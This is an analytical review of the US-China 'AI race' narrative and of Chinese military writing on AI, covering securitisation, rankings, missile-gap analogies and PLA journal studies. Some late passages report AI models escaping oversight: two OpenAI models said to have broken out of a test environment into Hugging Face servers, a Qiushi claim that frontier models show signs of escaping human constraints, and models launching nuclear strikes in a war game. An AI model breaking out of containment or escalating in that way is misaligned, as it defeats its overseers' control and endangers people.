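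There is no agreed definition of "winning the AI race", so an administration can choose one that suits its policy. This probably helps explain why the phrase has survived a change of government that reversed much else. It also makes bipartisan support for winning the race a poor guide to how Congress will vote on a particular chip rule or safety bill.

The historian Lawrence Freedman argues in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) that states can become locked into competitions as much through domestic pressure as through any real need abroad. Officials who doubt the race have to explain their doubts to a committee before they can discuss the budget, a step that officials who accept it can skip.

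### Securitisation

International relations scholars call part of this process securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a security threat serious enough to justify exceptional measures. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks use the idea to distinguish between similar phrases. "AI arms race" and "AI cold war" treat the other country as an enemy, while "AI competition" and "AI race" need not. "Cold war" also evokes military imagery and comparison with the Soviet Union. He and Heeks trace the term "AI cold war" to a Wired article of October 2018.

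One study of the race narrative covered 62 publications on US-China relations that had appeared by 2024, found through Google Scholar and Web of Science. It also covered documents from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks. Writers who accept the narrative argue that AI is a security matter because most civilian AI also has military uses, software is harder to contain within borders than missiles are, and both countries are investing in military AI. The exceptional measures associated with this view include export controls, screening of foreign investment and industrial policy.

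Critics in the same literature reply that the narrative exaggerates Chinese capabilities, serves technology firms and contractors, and causes harm. One example is the China Initiative, a federal programme of investigations that critics accused of racial profiling. Scientists of Chinese descent reported enough fear to consider leaving the United States or to stop applying for federal grants, which could undermine the country's effort to stay ahead in AI.

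A more recent case shows how securitisation makes dissent politically riskier. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI regulation. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propagandists were trying to stop Americans building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Linking the proposed rules to China let Kelly attack them without having to show that they were bad. The pressure has limits, however, since the two governments were considering official talks on AI at about the same time.

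The review is better at explaining how this argument works than at measuring its influence. A search for "AI cold war" mostly finds writers who already think the phrase is important, whether or not they approve of it. He and Heeks chose the policy documents by judgement because there were too many to search systematically. Real threats can also be securitised, and a minority of the publications accept that the narrative rests partly on real security concerns while criticising its consequences.

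### Counting what is public

Analysts with no contract or elected office to protect also produce rankings. According to CSET, the two militaries are hard to compare directly because it is difficult to establish how far either has got in developing and adopting AI. Both sides keep secret how well a targeting system performs in bad weather, and usually how many units have it. Papers, patents and model scores, by contrast, are public, regularly released and easy to chart.

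Which country leads depends on the measure. According to UTS (2025), an Australian university, the United States leads in highly cited papers, while China leads in total papers and patent filings. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, counts notable models, those a research group has judged important.

| Measure | Leader | Figure given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, total | China | None | UTS |
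| AI papers, most cited | United States | None | UTS |
| AI patent filings | China | Over 70 percent of the world total | UTS |
| AI patents held by firms | United States | More than China, the EU and the rest of the world combined | He and Heeks |
| Notable models, 2024 | United States | 40 to 15 | CFR |
| Government readiness for AI, 2024 | United States | First, with China 23rd | He and Heeks |

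Even for patents, which country leads depends on whether the analyst counts all filings or firms' patent holdings. The figures can also change for reasons unrelated to the rivalry. An earlier count, which He and Heeks quote, put the United States at 61 notable models and China at 15. If that count and the later one used the same definition, the gap narrowed from about four to one to less than three to one because the US count fell, while China's did not rise.

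Model scores have the opposite problem, because they can change too quickly to be a good measure of armed forces. Abiri reports that the performance gap between the leading American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, which is too short a time for any military to re-equip. A Cipher Brief article cites 2026 estimates that Chinese open models are three to seven months behind, and calls a lead of that size effectively meaningless in military terms. Yet the article's headline still describes a race, now won by "the fastest military" instead of the country with the best model.

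Siegel adds that few people in Washington know both AI and China well. Some Americans read China's 2017 AI plan as stating an ambition to become *the* leading AI power. Chinese has no articles, so the same words could mean *a* leading power. Siegel does not claim to know which reading is right, but a specialist would at least have pointed out the ambiguity.

The link between secrecy and ranking is plausible but rests mostly on inference. No study in this literature shows that analysts would stop ranking if they had better data. CSET's work on PLA procurement requests shows that outsiders can learn a good deal about what the PLA wants, but such research requires reading Chinese and takes much longer than counting patents.

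### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Critics often compare the race framing with two mistakes of the early Cold War. In 1955 the Soviet Union showed off a new long-range bomber at an air display near Moscow, reportedly flying the same few aircraft past more than once. American intelligence then predicted a Soviet force of hundreds. From 1956, photographs of Soviet airfields taken by U-2 spy planes showed far fewer bombers than the forecasts required.

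The second scare followed the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. Estimates of how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have rose into the hundreds. Some of the highest came from the US Air Force, which was asking for missiles of its own. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led American intelligence to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which meant the gap favoured the United States.

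He and Heeks quote the conclusion that Americans "have a history of overestimating the technological prowess of their competitors". Doubts about today's framing also come from inside the defence establishment. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and Project Maven, its best-known AI programme, which gave him as strong a professional reason as almost anyone to favour the "AI arms race" narrative. He was still challenging it in July 2025, according to CNAS's *Scaling Laws* (2025).

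The missile gap error arose under conditions similar to today's. Then as now, the important facts were secret, worst-case estimates were the safest ones for an analyst to give, and some of the people raising the alarm stood to gain from the response. But that error ended because cameras could count bombers and launch pads, and photographs are unlikely to show how good an army's AI is. An exaggerated AI gap could therefore last far longer than the missile gap did, as could a complacent belief that there is no gap.

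Public information about Chinese AI is also much better in one respect than what analysts had about Soviet missiles in 1957, because outsiders can test China's leading language models. The comparison with the missile gap applies to the military side, meaning the fielded systems and the units trained to use them.

The argument for racing no longer depends on the United States being behind, as Kennedy's version did. Wang warned in 2025 of falling behind, while Trump insists that "we are leading China", and both conclude that the country must race. A correction like the one in 1961 would therefore weaken the framing less today.

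The Soviet Union did eventually build the missiles, and by 1972 it had about 1,600 intercontinental missile launchers to the United States' 1,054. Americans who warned of a missile gap in the 1950s were badly wrong about the date and the numbers, but right that Moscow wanted such a force. Historians still argue over how much the American build-up of the early 1960s spurred the Soviet one. The missile gap shows that Americans have exaggerated before, but anyone who cites it to dismiss Chinese military AI would also need to show that the PLA is failing to build it.

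### Interested and sincere

The lobbying history does not show that people who profit from the race invented it. A warning can be correct even if the person giving it has a financial interest, as when a smoke alarm company warns about fires. Wang's claim about Chinese spending should be checked against data on that spending.

Many who make the race argument fear Chinese power for its own sake. An essay from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the Chinese Communist Party wants to replace societies founded on liberal principles with a totalitarian model, and that AI is central to the plan. Even readers who find this exaggerated can recognise it as a political conviction. Biden's officials, who had no product to sell, spoke of beating China in background conversations with reporters. Their chip controls also hurt some of the largest American technology companies, and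 the semiconductor industry as a whole would probably not have chosen them. Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, puts the damage to the industry in the hundreds of billions of dollars in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*.

Financial interest and belief are often impossible to separate, even in one person. Leopold Aschenbrenner published an essay in 2024 arguing that the free world's survival was at stake in the race to AGI, and soon afterwards started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. Liu reports that the fund manages over $1.5 billion. A cynic will say that the essay advertised the fund, but it is equally possible that Aschenbrenner believed what he wrote and invested accordingly.

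Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, is a harder case for both views. Triolo quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", and contrasts it with his later support for winning one. The change might reflect Anthropic's commercial position, or it might equally reflect how much more powerful AI became, and how much better China became at it, over seven years.

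The lobbying record justifies giving less weight to unsupported claims. When a company that wants fewer rules says that rules will hand victory to China, the statement alone provides almost no evidence, because the company would say it whether or not it was true. The company's motive matters little if it backs the claim with figures that others can check.

### The "dangerous fiction" argument

*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh develops this concern in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the most direct attack on the framing, which disputes its factual premise. Rendall and colleagues quote the paper as saying that the story that China is racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted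 by US-associated actors".

The supporting evidence comes mainly from the Chinese government's statements and spending. Its AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, as a state programme to build AGI would require. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time of Liu's article, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. In an essay for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke conclude that there is a race to AGI, but that it is between American companies.

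The danger is that the race framing could become self-fulfilling. If Chinese leaders believe that Washington is racing for permanent dominance, they may decide they have to race too. Liu gives a small example of how this can happen. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan, and a Chinese participant said its opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

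There is good evidence that Beijing has not made AGI a national priority, but the stronger claim that it does not want AGI is not well supported. Public plans are not good evidence about secret programmes, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. China's low spending may also reflect a shortage of advanced chips as much as a lack of ambition, in which case a larger supply could quickly change its behaviour.

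Both claims concern general AI, which most military AI does not depend on. A navy can compete hard for better sonar software, and an army for drones that survive jamming, even if no official believes in superintelligence. Some of Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence even points towards military competition, because a government that regards AI as something like electricity, to be spread through every factory and hospital, has no obvious reason to exclude its military. Triolo wrote in 2025 that the companies building China's most advanced models had little or no connection with its military. The House committees' reports of visits to Zhipu and of PLA orders for servers to run DeepSeek make that claim harder to maintain. The PLA could find these companies' models useful whether or not either company is racing towards AGI.

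## How Chinese officers and scholars describe the competition

American arguments for racing depend on what China's leaders and officers want from AI. Chinese authors have published thousands of articles about AI and war, but English-speaking analysts have examined only a small part of them. Analysts who read large numbers of these articles found that, at least until 2022, most Chinese experts who compared the two militaries thought China's was behind.

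Officers at military academies, engineers at defence companies and university researchers write most of the Chinese literature on military AI, largely for one another. Little of what they publish is policy. A study's findings also depend on which journals and search terms it uses, so a claim about "Chinese views" is only as reliable as its sample.

### The American yardstick

The study covering the longest period is *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a content analysis in Lancaster University's online repository. It examines every article in China's largest academic database whose title contains the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military", a total of 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 with more than 800,000 characters. The study combines a reading of all 140 with software that counts words and shows which ones appear together.

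The United States appears in 90 of the articles, or 64 percent, and accounts for more than half of all mentions of foreign countries. These counts measure attention to the United States rather than anxiety about it, because an author who surveys how foreign armies use AI will name it often, whatever they think of it.

The timing of the articles is more revealing. Qian Xiaojiang wrote the first in 1988, describing American decision-support software and telling Chinese readers to have "some sense of urgency". Very few others appeared until 2015. In late 2014 the US defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, had announced the Third Offset, a strategy that Chinese authors understood as a plan to use AI to widen the American lead. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and later that year the White House published two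 reports on AI. China's State Council issued a national AI plan in July 2017, and some foreign analysts found that its main objectives and detailed recommendations resembled those in the American reports.

The most cited of the 140 articles is about AlphaGo's military potential. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, argued in another 2016 article that falling behind in AI would be worse than falling behind in mechanization or informatization. According to Hu, an army can catch up in mechanization by buying equipment and in informatization if it has time, but it may never catch up in AI "because war may not give you time". Americans who favor racing China in AI can make the same argument.

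A few authors disagreed. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague idea of AI and "maximized imagination" would cause confusion and hold back the PLA's modernization. Such caution is rare in the sample, but people who write about "intelligent" warfare are likely to believe in the concept.

The study is good evidence that Chinese authors used the United States as both a benchmark and a model. It is weaker evidence that American programmes caused Chinese ones, because AI was improving quickly everywhere after 2015 and some of China's AI initiatives predate the American reports of 2016.

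### Authors who thought they were losing

In *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, Dahm (2020), a retired US Navy intelligence officer, reviewed what PLA authors wrote in official military media in 2019 and early 2020. Dahm found that they "uniformly" believed China was well behind the United States in military AI. They cited the Pentagon's AI strategy, its new Joint AI Center and the findings of Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on AI as evidence of American ambition.

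The Chinese writers' remedy was "overtaking on the curve". Just as a car can pass the leader on a bend, a military that trails in today's technology may get its chance when the technology changes direction. One of the articles that Dahm cites is titled "The Quiet Rise of an Artificial Intelligence Arms Race", so the language of racing is not only American. Dahm's essay is a good guide to the arguments in circulation, but it can't show how common they were, because it names only nine articles and describes no sampling method.

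A larger study, CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, examined 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020. It found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American investment. CSET compared their fears to the missile gap. If that comparison is right, each country has exaggerated the other's strength in AI.

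*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), also for CSET, is the fullest catalogue of Chinese complaints. Bresnick read 130 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, defence-industry researchers 16 and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. Authors from a Tsinghua University laboratory called Chinese military AI "still in its infancy" compared with that of other powers, a description Bresnick suspects is exaggerated.

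Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still records some data on paper and seldom digitizes it, so other units cannot use it to train their systems. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, and several authors doubted that exercises could substitute for combat data. Deception and confusion would make even data from a real battle hard to label. Other authors worried about underwater sensors, drones that lose their data links under jamming, and the lack of common standards for testing intelligent weapons.

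Bresnick selected the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they cannot show how pessimistic Chinese experts are in general. The other 71 articles raised no such problems. Bresnick also treated recommendations as evidence of weaknesses, reasoning that openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. This is sensible but will sometimes mislead, since an engineer may call for better sensors simply because every military wants them.

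All of this writing is at least four years old, and commentary on civilian AI has since changed in tone. Zhou (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, writes that the gap between Chinese and American frontier models keeps narrowing and that one independent tester ranked the Chinese model Kimi K3 fourth among 189. Zhou's evidence concerns commercial models. No comparable study has counted how many PLA authors still think their force is behind.

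### What the PLA's newspaper prints

For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, avoided the problem of search terms by reading all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the PLA Daily published in 2023. More than a third of them, 132, discussed military AI. Forty of the 132 dealt with command decisions, 27 with unmanned weapons, 14 with operations to influence what people think and feel, and ten with battlefield awareness.

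Takagi asked whether the PLA was overlooking AI's weaknesses and found that PLA writers described them at length. They wrote that unmanned weapons might act against their operators' intentions or start a war by accident, and that military operations might move faster than political leaders could follow. Some noted that language models only predict the next word and give unreliable answers on military subjects that their training data does not cover.

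The writers wanted to press on anyway. Some argued that larger models might acquire abilities that nobody can predict from today's. Others repeated the idea that first-class armies design wars while second-class ones respond to them. One compared the problems of conventional warfare to horse manure in early twentieth-century London, which had 300,000 horses. The manure problem looked insoluble until cars replaced the horses, and the writer suggested that AI might make old military problems irrelevant in the same way.

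Anyone who accepts the comparison can dismiss any objection to AI, however good, by predicting that it will eventually stop applying. Takagi likens this kind of thinking to 1920s theories that bombing alone could win wars.

The PLA Daily is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. Dahm describes its articles as carrying the military's tacit endorsement while being "far from authoritative guidance". Takagi's sample is therefore good evidence of what the PLA is content to let its officers read. Takagi goes further, concluding that the PLA itself is "deeply aware" of the dangers, but the officers who write about runaway drones may have no say over which drones the PLA buys.

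### What PLA researchers work on

The most recent large study is *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND. It reviews more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. The journal articles came from 16 journals, mostly in engineering and computing. Many of these journals do not put full texts online, so the researchers had only an abstract or summary for some articles.

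Most of the research concerned the kill chain, the sequence of finding a target, tracking it, deciding whether to strike, striking, and assessing the result. PLA researchers were working on almost every link, including spotting small targets from drones, recognising radar jamming, guessing whether an approaching drone is a scout or a decoy, and planning a missile's path. They also wanted to combine data from land, sea, air, space and cyber sensors, coordinate swarms, and keep data moving when an enemy disrupts communications.

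Two authors from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, wrote that commanders might eventually stop assigning each target to a particular aircraft or battery in advance. Commanders would instead issue a list of targets, and software would match each one with the most suitable available weapon, much as a ride-hailing service matches passengers with cars.

Logistics received less research but more publicity. Army, navy and air force units all reported using AI to manage warehouses. Researchers proposed using it to forecast aircraft fuel needs and equipment failures, and some imagined humanoid robots that would repair equipment in the field with portable 3D printers. Researchers at the PLA's logistics engineering university cautioned that energy supply, robot movement and unreliable algorithms remained obstacles.

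Wang and colleagues found concrete reports of AI in use for logistics, education and simulated training, but the PLA's publications described faster kill chains and cooperating swarms only as concepts. They also mention a state television programme from January 2026, after their main review period, that showed military researchers testing software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones.

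These articles also described a shortage of data, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat. Their proposed remedies included collecting more data, generating artificial data and designing algorithms that need less.

The PLA was also short of qualified people. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued that because AI cannot take responsibility for an action, officers must know what to ask it, where it fails and who is accountable. The PLA already has a stock phrase, the "five incapables", for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make their own decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Officers with these weaknesses are poorly equipped to overrule a computer. One paper suggested sending personnel to work temporarily on major civilian construction projects that use AI, to gain practical experience.

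### Where escalation appears

Wang and colleagues were struck by how little attention PLA authors paid to AI escaping human control, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, political instability, or the escalation of a crisis or limited clash into a larger war. The PLA authors wrote instead about hacked systems, false data, AI "hallucinations" and commanders who see only what the software shows them. Wang and colleagues call the omissions potential blind spots.

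The earlier studies had found a good deal about escalation.

| Study | Texts | Escalation |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | 58 journal articles, 2016–2020 | A main theme |
| Bresnick | 59 journal articles, 2020–2022 | A concern of most of the cited authors |
| Takagi | PLA Daily theory articles, 2023 | Among the dangers in many articles |
| Wang and colleagues | Articles from 16 mainly technical journals, plus news and commentary, 2024–2025 | Little discussed |

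The difference in sources is a simpler explanation than a loss of interest in the subject among PLA authors after 2023, though that may have happened too. Bresnick's search terms included "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which would turn up authors who worry about nuclear war. Wang and colleagues drew heavily on journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, whose contributors are more likely to discuss missile guidance. American engineering journals would probably give a similar impression of American thinking. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the PLA may discuss sensitive risks in classified journals or leave them to civilian specialists.

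An exception appeared within their review period in the PLA Daily, a newspaper they searched. On 21 January 2025 it ran a full-page article on war and artificial general intelligence by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who had written about AlphaGo nine years earlier. Most of the article uses the English abbreviation "AGI", which avoids the ambiguity of a Chinese term that can also mean "general-purpose AI".

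Rong and Hu accepted that AGI might reduce miscalculation by improving intelligence, but warned that it could also make leaders overconfident and, if it favoured the attacker, give each side a reason to strike first. They also saw a dilemma in deterrence, because an AI deters much less without the authority to fire, but granting that authority lets a machine make life-and-death decisions. They cited an experiment in which language models playing a war game launched nuclear attacks, and doubted that people could supervise something more intelligent than themselves. They advised embracing AGI boldly but cautiously, and guarding against a surprise attack by an enemy using it.

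The article shows that a prominent PLA thinker took the idea of transformative AI seriously and that the official newspaper was willing to print it, but not that the PLA has an AGI programme. Later PLA writing moved towards more practical subjects, such as using DeepSeek's models and connecting command systems.

### "No arms race" and overtaking

Beijing says publicly that it does not want an AI arms race with anyone. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) summarises official papers that call on all countries, especially major powers, to develop military AI prudently, keep it under human control and prevent an arms race.

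PLA authors and officers set more competitive goals. In 2017 Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who served on the Central Military Commission's staff, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wrote in 2025 that the strategy aims at "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries", which means getting well ahead of them rather than just catching up. The same double standard appears in the PLA's publicity. In February 2025 one of its official social media accounts accused Google of endangering the world by loosening its limits on military AI, while PLA researchers were publishing methods for drone swarms to strike several targets at once.

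The two positions can be reconciled, because a government can honestly prefer to avoid an arms race and still want a stronger military than its rival's. Washington could say the same. An arms race can therefore start even if neither government wants one. Qi, who teaches at Peking University, comes close to saying this. Qi writes that neither country is willing to look weak in military AI, and that both want to change the balance in their own favour as well as protect what they have. Qi adds that they could "win the race but lose security".

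Xiao, of Tsinghua University, rejects the race framing more completely in *Beyond the AI Race*. Xiao argues that the framing ignores how much AI depends on supply chains, researchers and open-source work that cross borders, rewards speed over safety, and makes sharing information about risks politically awkward. Xiao also says it deepens mistrust, because each government starts to read the other's precautions as hostile moves.

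The third objection matters most for armed forces. Xiao points out that a faulty AI system can behave much like one carrying out an attack, and that a government that already expects hostility is more likely to assume it is under attack. The essay addresses both countries but does not mention the PLA or PLA authors' talk of overtaking. Its case would be stronger if it did, since an American reader of Liu or Fu has some reason to think China is competing to win.

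In November 2026 the warning about control came from a source much closer to the Party leadership, an essay in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026) warned that intelligent command systems shorten the time for military decisions and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. It also said that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival.

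*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. It adds that the essay does not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, but the reference to human survival leaves little doubt that the author considers the danger serious.

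The essay also says unnamed "individual countries" have made cooperation on military AI harder by treating AI as a security matter and restricting exports. *Qiushi* had already used an AI accident against the United States in July, when Zhong (2026), in *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, described how two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Zhong presented the incident as proof that American policy neglects safety. The incident was real, and Zhong's warning could be sincere even if it also serves as propaganda.

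The proposed remedies are modest. A companion piece, Qiushi's *Jointly Build a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and leaving limits on autonomous weapons to long-term dialogue. Three days after the essay appeared, Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. Jacquesthibs reports that Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's short published record of the meeting adds little detail.

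### The mirror effect

American and Chinese analysts often use the other country's plans as proof that their own is behind. The White House's 2016 reports worried Chinese strategists and helped shape China's 2017 national plan, which some Americans then read as a bid for supremacy. By 2020, Chinese military authors were citing the Pentagon's AI strategy and its new AI centre as reasons to hurry. Bresnick calls the Chinese side of this pattern an "inverse anxiety".

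This is partly because people know their own military from the inside and their rival's mostly from what it publishes. An instructor at the Dalian Naval Academy sees data left on paper, but knows the Pentagon through its strategies, budgets and announcements of new programmes. An American official knows which US projects are late and reads about China's targets for 2027 and 2035. Both compare their own side's problems with the other side's ambitions, which makes their own military look worse than it is.

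According to the Lancaster-hosted study, American anxiety is mostly about losing a lead and Chinese anxiety about closing a gap. Both can be partly justified, because an American may be worrying about China's drone factories and a Chinese officer about American combat data.

The mirror effect is useful but limited evidence on whether the rivalry drives military spending. It shows that authors on both sides justify spending by pointing to the rival, but not how much of either budget would disappear if they stopped. Qi adds that both sides may recognise the common danger and still not escape it, because suspicion can keep each reacting to the other.

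### How far to trust the self-criticism

Chinese authors who say that the PLA is behind may be telling the truth, but they may also want funding. CSET found that experts frequently cited the gap with the United States to justify more research and investment. In Bresnick's sample, the vice-chairman of a sensor industry alliance wrote that Chinese sensors were much worse than the best foreign ones, then recommended government funding for sensor companies. The author had an obvious reason to make this claim, though it may still be true.

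A third possibility is that self-criticism is partly a political ritual, in which authors admit to backwardness before calling for greater effort. Qian's 1988 call for urgency closely resembles the articles of 2017, and a stock phrase such as the "five incapables" lets an author criticise officers in terms the PLA has already approved. None of the studies tests this explanation, and nobody has compared articles on AI with PLA writing on other subjects to see whether both contain the same admissions.

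A criticism deserves more weight when it is specific and its author has little to gain from it. An author risks almost nothing by writing "in its infancy." The complaint from Dalian that data stays on paper is more believable, because it describes a dull, fixable failing in the authors' own service. Li and Du's warning against hasty reform also deserves some weight, since they are arguing against the enthusiasm that brings in research money. The shortage of data is probably real, since it appears in all four samples between 2016 and 2025, although authors who read one another can also repeat one another's complaints. PLA procurement requests offer a separate check, because they show what the force is trying to buy.

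Bresnick notes that authors may censor themselves and that the state may remove whole publications, so the worst problems could be missing from the published literature. The best results could be missing too, because people who know about a secret breakthrough are unlikely to describe it in a journal.

Even a candid article is not a statement of PLA policy. Bresnick does not claim that the writers influence the PLA, and many of them have no access to its most advanced systems. Wang and colleagues could not tell which articles mattered most because the articles were too recent for citation counts to mean much. They propose comparing the journals with PLA exercises and deployments to learn how often published ideas reach units and whether the research is a reliable early sign of what the PLA will field.

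## How alarm and scepticism about Chinese military AI have alternated since 2017

Foreign analysts have been trying to judge the PLA from early signs of this kind for about ten years, and the prevailing public view has swung between alarm and doubt several times. Alarm was louder from 2017 to 2021, doubt was louder from late 2022 to the end of 2024, and alarm was louder again after January 2025. In spring 2026, an alarmed assessment and a sceptical one appeared just over five weeks apart. Most of the events behind these swings were civilian, such as a game of Go or the release of a chatbot. The conclusions of careful studies changed much less than the headlines did.

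### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

American alarm began before China published its national AI plan. In February 2017 The New York Times' *China Gains on the U.S. in the Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* (2017) reported that the United States no longer had a "strategic monopoly" on the technology. AlphaGo's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 had already shocked Chinese officials. Ding (2018) noted in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that two professors who advised on the national plan called the match a "Sputnik moment". The plan followed in July 2017 and gave Americans a target date to worry about. It called for China to become the world's "premier" centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth a trillion yuan (about $150 billion) a year.

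Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, examined the PLA's pursuit of military AI. The title refers to a moment, imagined by some PLA thinkers, when combat becomes too fast for humans to follow. Kania drew on Chinese media, government plans, patents and military journals, and found plenty of activity. CETC, a state-owned electronics group, flew a swarm of 67 small fixed-wing drones in November 2016 and one of 119 the following June. In September 2017 an AI system beat human teams by seven games to one in a war-gaming final at the PLA's National Defence University. Kania concluded that China might equal or surpass the United States in AI, and that the American military should treat the PLA as a "true peer competitor".

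The study contains nearly as many reasons for caution as for alarm. Kania wrote that nobody could judge how sophisticated the reported advances were without more technical detail, and found no sign of a formal PLA strategy for AI. China still trailed in the most advanced research and had about 50,000 people in AI jobs, against 850,000 in the United States. The PLA's habit of centralising command could either encourage or hinder its adoption of AI, because generals who distrust their subordinates might welcome a machine that replaces them or might distrust the machine too.

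The debate in Washington was less careful. Ding describes the spread of media reports about an AI arms race in 2017, and a National Security Council memo for President Trump about 5G mobile networks that mentioned China winning the "algorithm battles".

Ding, then at Oxford, listed "China is winning the AI arms race" among four myths and built an index to test it. The index averages each country's estimated share of the world total for four drivers of AI progress: chips, data, research and commercial activity. China scored 17 and the United States 33. China led only in data, which would have to count more than four times as much as each of the other drivers to bring the two countries level. Ding measured data by the number of mobile phone users, which is a reasonable stand-in for an online retailer's data but useless for a navy's sonar recordings. The index therefore compares the two economies,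 not their militaries. Ding found little material evidence of military AI in the PLA and described much of the Chinese academic writing about it as speculative. But Ding expected all four services to keep adopting unmanned vehicles, and thought that these, combined with advances in swarms and missiles, could challenge the American military in the Pacific.

Gregory Allen visited China four times in the second half of 2018 and described his conversations there in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019). Allen reported that Chinese officials and companies believed they had largely closed the gap in AI research and commercial products. They also saw a chance to leapfrog the United States, which would keep paying for aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft, while China, with fewer of these to protect, could buy cheap autonomous submarines that threatened the carriers. The PLA was also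 paying for AI research, which is stronger evidence than an official's confidence. Allen found that its National University of Defense Technology had set up two research centres for AI and unmanned systems in early 2018, and that each already had more than 100 researchers.

Allen's sources also openly said that China lacked top researchers, technical standards, software and chips. A Tsinghua University study counted 977 leading AI researchers in China and 5,518 in the United States. Readers could therefore find either a warning or some reassurance in the report, depending on which part they quoted.

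### Warnings from Washington, 2019 to 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, with Eric Schmidt as chair and Robert Work as vice-chair. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and that China could become the world leader within a decade if trends did not change. It wanted the American armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025. Much of this criticised American institutions and judged the PLA only indirectly. The commissioners also admitted that measuring the security implications of AI at a single moment was hard, like trying "to catch lightning in a bottle" (quoted in CSET's *Deconstructing China's Vision for the Future of Warfare*).

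Some of the scepticism came from the Pentagon itself. In July 2020 Nand Mulchandani, the acting head of its Joint AI Center, told reporters that the United States still led in the most important military applications. Mulchandani said leadership in military AI was "inherently application specific and context specific", according to The Washington Times (2020). Six weeks later, Medill News Service's *China thinks it has found a way to surpass the U.S. military* (2020) reported that the American military had the edge for the time being, but cited doubts in a RAND study that the Pentagon's plans could preserve it indefinitely.

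Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer, gave the bluntest warning in October 2021, after resigning in protest at the slow pace of technological change in the military. He told the Financial Times that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that the contest was "already over in my opinion". The interview led to headlines such as DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021). Taipei Times (2021) reported the interview alongside Western intelligence assessments that China would probably dominate many emerging technologies, including AI, within about a decade.

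Chaillan then objected to the coverage, writing on LinkedIn that "I never said we lost", according to Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer* (2021), and explaining that the United States would have no chance unless it woke up. That is hard to reconcile with "already over", so the headlines were partly understandable. The interview was weak evidence about China anyway, because Chaillan knew the Pentagon's software programmes from the inside but had no comparable view of the PLA's.

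### What 343 contracts showed

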